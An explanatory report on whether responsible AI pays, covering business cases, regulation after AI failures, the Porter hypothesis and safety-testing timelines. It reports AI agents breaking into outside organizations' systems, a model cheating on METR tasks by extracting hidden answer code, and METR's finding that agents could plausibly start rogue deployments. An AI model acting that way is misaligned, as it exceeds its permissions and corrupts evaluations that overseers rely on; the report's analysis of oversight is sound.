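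EY, a consulting firm, reports from its own survey that companies with measures such as real-time monitoring and oversight committees do better on revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. It also reports that nearly every company surveyed had lost money through AI incidents, with average losses above $4.4 million. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The governance measures may not have caused the better results, since a well-run company may be good at both governance and making money.

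*Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) comes from PwC, which also sells such advice. In its simulation, companies with a full responsible AI program had revenues up to 3.5 percent higher, and valuations up to 4 percent higher, than companies that only complied with the rules. The program cost an extra 10 percent of the AI budget and cut the chance of an incident by up to half.

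Some of the simulation's inputs were guesses. The PwC team started with 233 recorded incidents in 2024 and about a million mid-sized and large organizations that use AI, which gives an annual risk of about 0.02 percent. They assumed that the record contained one in ten publicized incidents and that unpublicized incidents were ten times as common as publicized ones. Together, these assumptions raised the estimate a hundredfold, to 2 percent.

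The consultants' figures are hard to reconcile. PwC assumed that 2 percent of companies have an incident each year, 8 percent of organizations in the McKinsey survey reported ever having one, and EY found losses at nearly every company. The three probably defined incidents differently, and the definition greatly affects the business case. If an incident costs $4.4 million and a responsible AI program halves its probability, the program saves an average of $44,000 a year at a 2 percent risk and $176,000 at 8 percent. If every company has an incident every year, it saves $2.2 million. At the lower rates, a large program would have to pay for itself mainly through trust, and PwC's estimate of the gain from trust comes from its simulation, not from observed customers.

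### More incidents and less transparency

If customers strongly rewarded responsible AI, we would expect safeguards and openness to improve as the market grows. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Over the same period, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. According to Stanford HAI, the gaps in disclosure are largest for training data, computing resources and effects after release.

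Many companies are also experimenting with AI faster than they are developing accountability, skills and oversight, according to the AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which studied almost 3,000 companies.

The 55 percent rise in recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If AI use grew faster than that, the risk per use fell. The database also depends on news coverage, especially in English, and journalists may have paid more attention to AI in 2025.

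The fall in transparency is harder to reconcile with the claim that trustworthiness wins customers. Changes in the companies or criteria that the index covers could explain some of the fall. But the score is well below its 2024 level, which suggests that developers do not expect to lose many customers by disclosing less.

Buyers would also struggle to compare developers on responsibility. Stanford HAI checked which test results the developers of seven prominent models had published. Nearly all published scores on the standard capability benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had scores on more than two of the nine responsible AI benchmarks. Buyers who want the least biased model therefore mostly have to run the tests themselves.

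### Companies that withdrew or loosened their AI systems

In 2022, Microsoft restricted access to its emotion-recognition tools over fairness concerns, giving up features with commercial promise. Xiong and colleagues argue that this protected trust in the company's main AI products. Their claim is plausible, but they present no sales figures, and they also cite the decision as an example of fairness limiting innovation.

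Amazon developed a tool to screen its own job applicants but eventually scrapped it because it had learned from biased data to mark down women. The wasted development money supports the view that a biased system can be a bad investment. But the tool was for internal use, so the case doesn't show whether customers reward fairness.

Loosening safeguards can also hurt a company. In July 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok to filter less of its output. Grok then produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and users spread screenshots within hours. According to Stanford HAI, xAI removed the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text responses. The failure damaged xAI's reputation, though public anger does not always reduce sales.

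By contrast, DALL·E 2's cautious limits, discussed in the first section, may have helped less restricted competitors spread. None of these cases isolates the effect of an ethical decision on revenue, but they suggest that a company is more likely to suffer commercially when a failure is easy to see and share, as Grok's was.

### Which ethical properties can customers observe and pay for?

The AI risks that companies work to reduce give some indication of what they think is worth paying for. The table shows the percentage of organizations in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey that said they were actively working to reduce each risk.

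| Risk | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 55 | 71 |
| Cybersecurity | 53 | 61 |
| Regulatory compliance | 50 | 53 |
| Personal privacy | 46 | 44 |
| Explainability | 26 | 23 |
| Equity and fairness | 29 | 22 |

Organizations increased their work on accuracy and security, where failures often hurt the organization itself, but reduced their work on fairness, where failures often hurt applicants, patients or defendants who did not choose the system.

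Accuracy on the customer's own tasks has the best commercial prospects because customers benefit from it directly and can check at least some of the results. But Anthis and colleagues found that people paid for only part of the improvement when they could see every error. Customers can also easily see whether an explanation is clear, though a convincing explanation can be wrong.

Customers value security and privacy but can't easily check them. A business can ask a supplier for an audit or a certificate, and 36 percent of organizations in the Stanford HAI survey said ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, influenced their decisions. Consumers have less power to demand such proof and may learn about a weakness only after a breach.

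Fairness is even harder to sell, because one person's experience cannot reveal a difference between groups. A woman rejected by a hiring tool does not know how it would have treated a man with the same record. The employer could find out by comparing many decisions, but it has a commercial reason to look only if it fears a lawsuit, bad publicity or the loss of good candidates. Honesty can also be hard to sell, because some users prefer a model that agrees with them.

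Customers have the least reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, such as refusals to help with an attack. They may notice these safeguards only when one blocks a harmless request of their own. Some businesses will still prefer a careful supplier, out of principle or because they fear a scandal.

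## Do failures bring regulation, and does regulation slow innovation?

Customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, but the threat of regulation could give companies a reason to build them. The argument is that failures lead governments to write rules and rules slow innovation, so a company that wants to keep innovating should avoid failures. The evidence only partly supports each claim. Governments have acted within weeks of some visible failures, mostly against the company responsible and with powers they already had. New industry-wide rules have been slower and less certain, and their measured effects on innovation range from large losses to gains.

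### Five failures and what followed

| Failure | Government response | Time to first response | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women (2018) | San Francisco and other US cities banned police face recognition | 15 months | Police and all suppliers |
| ChatGPT leaked some users' chat titles and payment details (2023) | Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | About 10 days | OpenAI |
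| A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian (2023) | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | 3 weeks | Cruise |
| Grok made sexualized images of real people (2025–26) | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain and the EU opened investigations | About 2 weeks | Mainly xAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organizations' systems (2026) | The White House Accord; EU requests for information | 2 to 3 months | Six companies, lightly |

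The link between failure and response is weakest for face recognition. San Francisco banned its use by police and other city agencies in May 2019, 15 months after the Gender Shades audit. City officials also objected to mass surveillance, which more accurate systems would make easier. The ban applied regardless of accuracy, so no supplier could win back the city's business by reducing its system's errors.

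Virginia all but banned local police from using face recognition in 2021. A year later it allowed them to use systems that had found at least 98 percent of true matches in NIST's tests, with little difference between demographic groups. The later law was looser, but it gave suppliers a better reason to make their systems more accurate and reduce differences between groups.

Italy's order affected one company, and only briefly. After the leak in March 2023, the data protection authority also objected that OpenAI had no age check and no legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The order led to these changes without visibly slowing the spread of ChatGPT. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI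 €15 million, which the company contested.

In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, though it cited growing competition as one reason.

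Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. Waymo had other advantages, including funding from its parent company, Alphabet. Still, this case best fits the regulatory claim, because California penalized the company that failed and left its competitor free to grow.

The Grok scandal led to both kinds of response. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to edit photos of real women and children into sexualized images. Regulators investigated the companies responsible, and xAI restricted the feature. But the British government also brought into force a law making it a crime to create such images without consent, and promised to ban tools designed for the purpose. Those measures apply to everyone, but they require little change from developers that already block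 such images.

The fastest responses all relied on existing powers, such as a driving permit or a privacy law. In each case the failure was also easy to understand and had identifiable victims. However, these cases are well known partly because governments reacted, so they cannot show how often a failure leads to action.

### From agent break-ins to the White House Accord

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

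The US government had started to reconsider its hands-off approach before that. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, because a new class of models could find security flaws quickly and precisely. Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public over safety concerns. A company's caution may therefore do little to prevent regulation when regulators are worried about the capability itself.

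The break-ins added pressure. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in improving AI convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow its advance. On September 29, about two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

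Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so the government could still impose tougher rules. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

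To carry out the Accord, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their wording on board review is weaker, saying only that they "will aim to" have independent board committees review compliance by that date.

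The Accord places the same small burden on each company that accepted it. The disclosed break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organizations involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted the same commitments. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and in his model it does not slow their race. A company that expects only this kind of response to a failure has little reason to spend much on preventing the next one.

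Voluntary arrangements also let companies decline to take part. White notes that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, which raised concerns about US companies' cooperation with safety agencies abroad.

Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI heavily either. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that months before the first break-ins, the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by their own staff. OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

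### Europe's planned investigations

The European Commission has stronger powers than the Accord creates. The EU's AI Act requires developers to be transparent and reduce risks, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the break-ins and could open them in December or January. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, so a company with sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

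The AI Office had asked both companies in October for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected organizations in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a press report, the office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

This is enforcement of an existing law, and any fine would fall on the companies that had the incidents. But the AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the research exemption applies,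 a company could face a large fine for a careless release but none for a careless experiment, even when both harm outsiders.

A fine could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did here. Regulators can avoid this by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure itself. California took a step toward this when it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

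### Failures that brought no new rules

xAI's chatbot Grok caused public outrage in July 2025 by producing antisemitic messages. But within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, similar to those it gave xAI's rivals Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act even though recorded incidents were rising. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. The delay gave companies that had waited more time to prepare, so those that had prepared early gained less from doing so than they had expected.

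The delay also shows that the two steps of the argument are in tension. The more strongly politicians believe that regulation slows innovation, the more reason they have not to regulate after a failure, and the less companies need to fear that a failure will bring regulation.

### The Porter hypothesis

The idea that rules can help innovation comes from environmental economics. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed environmental standards can lead companies to innovations that offset part of the cost of compliance, or more than all of it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

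Porter and van der Linde argued that even companies seeking profit miss profitable improvements when no law requires them, because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They cited a voluntary US program in which companies reviewed their use of electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. Regulation can draw attention to such waste. It can also reduce uncertainty about whether an investment will pay off, and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by avoiding the expense.

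Their examples include Raytheon, an electronics company that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this would be impossible, but they then found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved the average quality of the boards. Dow Chemical spent $250,000 redesigning a process after regulators required it to close some waste ponds, and saved $2.4 million a year.

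Porter and van der Linde also argued that strict rules can work better than lax ones, because a strict rule may force a company to redesign its process, while a lax one lets it treat the waste at the end. But they chose successful cases and acknowledged that nobody had broadly counted such savings. They also accepted that innovation does not always cover the cost of complying, especially at first.

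Researchers now separate three versions of the hypothesis:

- The weak version holds that regulation causes some innovation.
- The narrow version holds that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose the method, cause more innovation than rules that prescribe the method.
- The strong version holds that the innovation more than pays for compliance, so regulated companies end up better off.

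If a rule costs a company $10 million and leads to an invention that saves $4 million, the weak version is true because the rule led to innovation, but the strong version is false because the savings don't cover the cost.

Research on environmental rules mostly follows this pattern. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* reviewed 1,035 publications and found consistent support for the weak and narrow versions of the hypothesis, while support for the strong version depended on the context. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. That does not necessarily mean total innovation rose, because companies may have moved engineers from other projects.

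Regulation can cost companies much more than it saves them. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* describes a study by Lanoie and colleagues in which regulation raised spending on research but reduced business performance overall. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarizes an early reply to Porter by Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney. They noted that the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while companies saved an estimated $2 billion or less. The comparison leaves out cleaner air and water, which are the purpose of the rules but mostly benefit the public rather than the companies.

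The hypothesis probably applies better to some kinds of ethics work than others. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that reduces it can save money. Errors on one group of users are similar, since a developer required to measure them may find a cheap way to improve its product. This is roughly what happened after the face analysis audits, though the pressure came from publicity. A company required to refuse help with cyberattacks removes no comparable waste, so it should expect smaller savings.

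### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, shows how much a broad rule can slow innovation. Since May 2018, it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and has given people the right to see, correct and erase their data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's app store at some point between July 2016 and October 2019.

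More than a third of available apps disappeared when the EU's data protection law took effect. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study, reports that departures rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 per quarter. Few users would have noticed, because the apps that left had a combined market share of about 3.3 percent.

The fall in new apps mattered more. The rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent, and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. Developers cannot tell in advance which ideas are weak, so higher costs also stop some that would have succeeded.

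Suppose ten planned apps cost $100,000 each to develop. One will earn $920,000 and the other nine will earn $20,000 each, but nobody knows which is which. Each app then has expected revenue of $110,000, so developers build all ten. If a new law raises the cost to $120,000, they build none, and the public loses the successful app. If developers could have predicted the winner, they would have built it with or without the law.

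Janßen and colleagues used a model of the whole market to estimate that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from products beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. They also estimated that total app use, and therefore revenue, would fall by 30.6 percent.

These estimates have two important limits. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that handle the data of people in the EU, so the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. They relied largely on changes over time, so other changes in Google's store in 2018 could have contributed to the fall. The estimate of consumer surplus counts the loss of apps but not the value of better privacy.

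The law did make apps less intrusive. Weighted by use, the share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from 57 to 47 percent, though part of this drop continued an earlier trend. The law also penalized the developers whose practices it was meant to change, since apps that depended on sensitive data were more likely to disappear than those that earned money from in-app purchases.

But it burdened the others too. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 85 percent said administrative work was a challenge. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. By April 2022, European authorities had also imposed 1,054 fines on violators, worth more than €1.6 billion in total.

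### French companies with almost 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, found a much smaller effect. French companies with 50 or more employees have extra duties under labor law, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. A company about to reach 50 employees therefore has less reason to grow, or to invent something that would make it grow.

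The researchers found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Companies near that size might differ from others in some way unrelated to the regulation, so the researchers also looked at changes in export markets. Companies usually innovate more when foreign demand for their kind of product rises, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

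Using these patterns in a model of the economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce total innovation by about 5.7 percent. That would lower annual economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies innovating less once they reach a certain size.

The rules reduced incremental innovation (small improvements) but not radical inventions. An invented example shows why. A company has 48 employees, and the extra duties would cost it €50,000 a year. A small improvement that requires four more employees and earns €30,000 is no longer worth making, but a breakthrough that requires 40 more and earns €400,000 still is. However, Aghion and colleagues cite a comparison of multinational companies across countries in which strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

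The French rules govern labor, but AI laws also use thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of such models have extra duties. If the French pattern holds for AI, a developer might keep a model just below the threshold, while one that intends to go far above it would hardly change its plans.

### Evidence on AI rules themselves

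There is little direct evidence about the effects of AI rules, partly because the AI Office could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Most of the debate still relies on comparisons with other industries.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the AI Act makes innovation possible because it puts heavier duties on riskier uses and leaves others mostly free. The paper doesn't present this as a measured result, and it acknowledges opposing views. The Draghi report on European competitiveness warns that too much regulation could hold back the EU's digital economy, and other critics find the Act's risk categories too rigid.

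*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries do not have to choose between regulation and innovation. Its best evidence comes from a British regulatory sandbox, a program in which financial technology companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15 percent, and they were 50 percent more likely to raise capital. But a sandbox gives companies help and contact with the regulator, so its success does not show that stricter rules would have the same effect.

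The paper also offers what it calls early data from AI-specific regulation. This includes a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. The survey does not test whether clear rules also attract investment in AI, though they may well do so. The paper also counts as early data a theoretical model of competition between countries, in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers.

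### How careful should a company be?

A company can estimate how much it saves in penalties by taking care if it multiplies the reduction in the chance of failure, the chance that a regulator acts, and the cost of the penalty. Suppose that $2 million of testing cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10 to 5 percent, and the penalty is $100 million. If the regulator always acts, the testing saves an average of $5 million and is worth doing. If the regulator acts after only one failure in four, the savings fall to $1.25 million, which is less than the testing costs. Companies that need a permit, as Cruise did, are closer to the first case than those bound only by the Accord.

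The calculation changes if any company's failure leads to a rule for everyone. If five companies each have a 10 percent chance of such a failure in a year, the chance of a rule is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one company halves its own risk, the chance of a rule falls only to 38 percent. If the rule would cost each company $100 million, the careful company saves an average of $3.3 million, and its four competitors together save $13 million without reducing their own risk.

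Preparing for the rule may be worth more than trying to prevent it. If the careful company already does most of what the rule would require, compliance might cost it $20 million instead of $100 million. With a 38 percent chance of a rule, that $80 million saving is worth about $30 million on average. But the company benefits only if lawmakers choose a rule that rewards its work. Virginia's 2022 law let a supplier that had reduced its errors sell to the police, while under San Francisco's ban the same work earned the supplier nothing.

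## How much time does responsible development take?

A company needs time to prevent a failure or prepare for a rule. Some of this is working time, which the company can shorten by hiring more people or buying more computing. The rest is waiting time, such as the two years a harm might take to appear, which extra staff cannot shorten.

Consulting the people a system will affect takes both staff and waiting time. A hospital with enough staff could interview twenty nurses in a day. But if a patients' group meets once a month, developers can't revise a design until the group has commented on it, and the group can't judge the revision until at least the next month's meeting.

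Checking data mostly takes staff time. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics staff at technology companies. One interviewee said product teams may lack the money to replace or relabel a faulty data set and the staff to test a model for fairness. A company can pay for the data, the relabeling and the staff. It has to wait only if the correct label depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a patient will be ill next year, and old records can't be used instead.

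### A trial that took almost five years

Tracking what happens to people after a system is in use can take much longer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

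The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. They then had to wait for interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The main results came out in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman joined.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
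| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers did not have to wait for the figures on cancers found at screening, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives, or for an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that this analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with equal rates of false positives. But the researchers could not tell from those numbers how many cancers the radiologists had missed. They needed to know that to calculate sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including those that appear later. With AI, sensitivity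 was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. So the researchers had to wait to measure performance as well as safety.

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time.

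The trial's main question, whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent, was easier to answer. The estimated rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the researchers could rule out an increase that large. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. In this case the safer way of screening was also better and required less work, but it took years to establish that.

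With more money, the researchers might have added clinics and recruited the women in less than 20 months. They might also have shortened the 13 months between the end of the follow-up and publication, but they could not have shortened the two-year follow-up itself. A larger trial could also have settled whether AI reduces interval cancers, but it would have needed more than five times as many women if the difference between the groups had stayed the same.

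AI changed a great deal in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-4 three months after the last woman joined the trial, and GPT-5 five months before the results appeared. Screening software uses a different kind of model, but it changes too. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of the screening program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so a hospital that buys a later version has to judge whether the results still apply. Researchers could quickly test that version on the trial's old mammograms, because they now know which women developed cancer, but this would not show how radiologists respond to its advice.

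Waiting also meant that radiologists found fewer cancers at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a difference of about 140 for every 100,000 women screened without it during those years. Nobody could have known this in 2021, when it was still possible that AI would make screening worse.

### Ethics reviews and launch dates

Most software companies work to much shorter schedules. Ali and colleagues found that product teams usually welcomed ethics staff but resisted advice that would delay a launch. One interviewee recalled teams replying, "We don't have time for this". Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when large changes had to be rushed or were no longer possible.

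A later launch date would not have solved every problem ethics staff faced. Engineers asked them what fairness score a product had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody had a clear answer. Companies also reorganized so often that one intern had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff lost contacts they had spent time building. Several interviewees mentioned a case where the best solution was not to use AI for the feature.

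These interviews are good evidence of how such conflicts arise, but not of how common they are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have had unusually bad experiences.

### How long outside testers get

At the companies that build the most advanced models, the dispute is about weeks of safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests from months to days, and its sources blamed competition. The article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), draws on accounts from eight people familiar with the testing. They said testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of a later model, o3, got less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the tests.

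OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Former staff also complained that the company tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical".

Public documents support part of the report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and a person only spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. Many companies also disclose no times.

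| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Several outside experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
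| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods have become much shorter since GPT-4, though not steadily. METR had more time with o3 than the newspaper's sources described. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the models in the table released since then, only GPT-5 came close, as METR received access to it four weeks before release.

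In one to three weeks, external testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop.

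Some of this is working time. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of testers, so a longer period means more hours of expert work, and a larger team could provide some of those hours sooner. They also point out that the developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

An audit can become outdated in the same way as a medical trial. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not make them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned the next assessment for late 2026.

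### How much time can automation save?

OpenAI's claim about automated tests is plausible. A developer can run thousands of tests at once and reuse them on the next model. It can also have the new model write the next reply in conversations people had with an older model, and use those replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave. This replaces some of the waiting, but it cannot reveal problems with uses nobody has tried yet.

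But fast tests can be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR ignored those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but still judged, partly from test scores provided by OpenAI, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

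Developing a good test can take longer than running it. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that an auditor could check. More computing power will not help much until researchers know what to measure.

Some tests also have a minimum length. If an agent's task lasts three days, a developer can run a thousand copies at once but still has to wait three days for any of them to finish. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90, before a company's own staff can use a new model for other work. One reason is that short tests make it harder to find problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents.

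Checking a fix adds time because testers can't start until the fix is finished. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and that its own testing had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

### Does early ethics work speed up delivery?

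Some supporters of responsible AI even argue that it saves time, because finding problems early avoids rebuilding the product later. The ethics staff in the interview study reported good experiences with reviews at the design stage, when their advice could still shape the product. But they have a professional interest in early reviews, and Ali and colleagues did not measure how much time the reviews saved.

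The other evidence is weak too. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey from the section on customers, almost as many respondents said responsible AI policies had delayed products as said the policies had sped them up.

Whether an early review saves time depends on how likely a problem is. In an invented example, the review takes two weeks, and fixing a problem at that stage takes one more week. Fixing the same problem just before launch takes twelve weeks. If the chance of a problem is p, the early review and any fix take 2 + p weeks on average, compared with 12p weeks if the team skips the review. The review saves time when p is more than 2/11, or about 18 percent.

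The claim that early ethics review saves time assumes the company would fix problems before launch. If it would launch anyway, as some of the teams in the interviews seem to have done, the review only delays the product. So early ethics work speeds up delivery mainly at companies that already refuse to release faulty products, or that have to fix them because of a regulator or an important customer.

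### Releasing one product later or slowing the whole field

Even when ethics work delays a product, it may not slow progress. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and tests each one for two months while its developers work on the next. It still releases a model every six months, but each arrives two months later than it would without testing. If the developers had to wait for the results before starting the next model, the company would release one every eight months. The Swedish trial was like the first case, because it did not stop anyone from developing better screening software.

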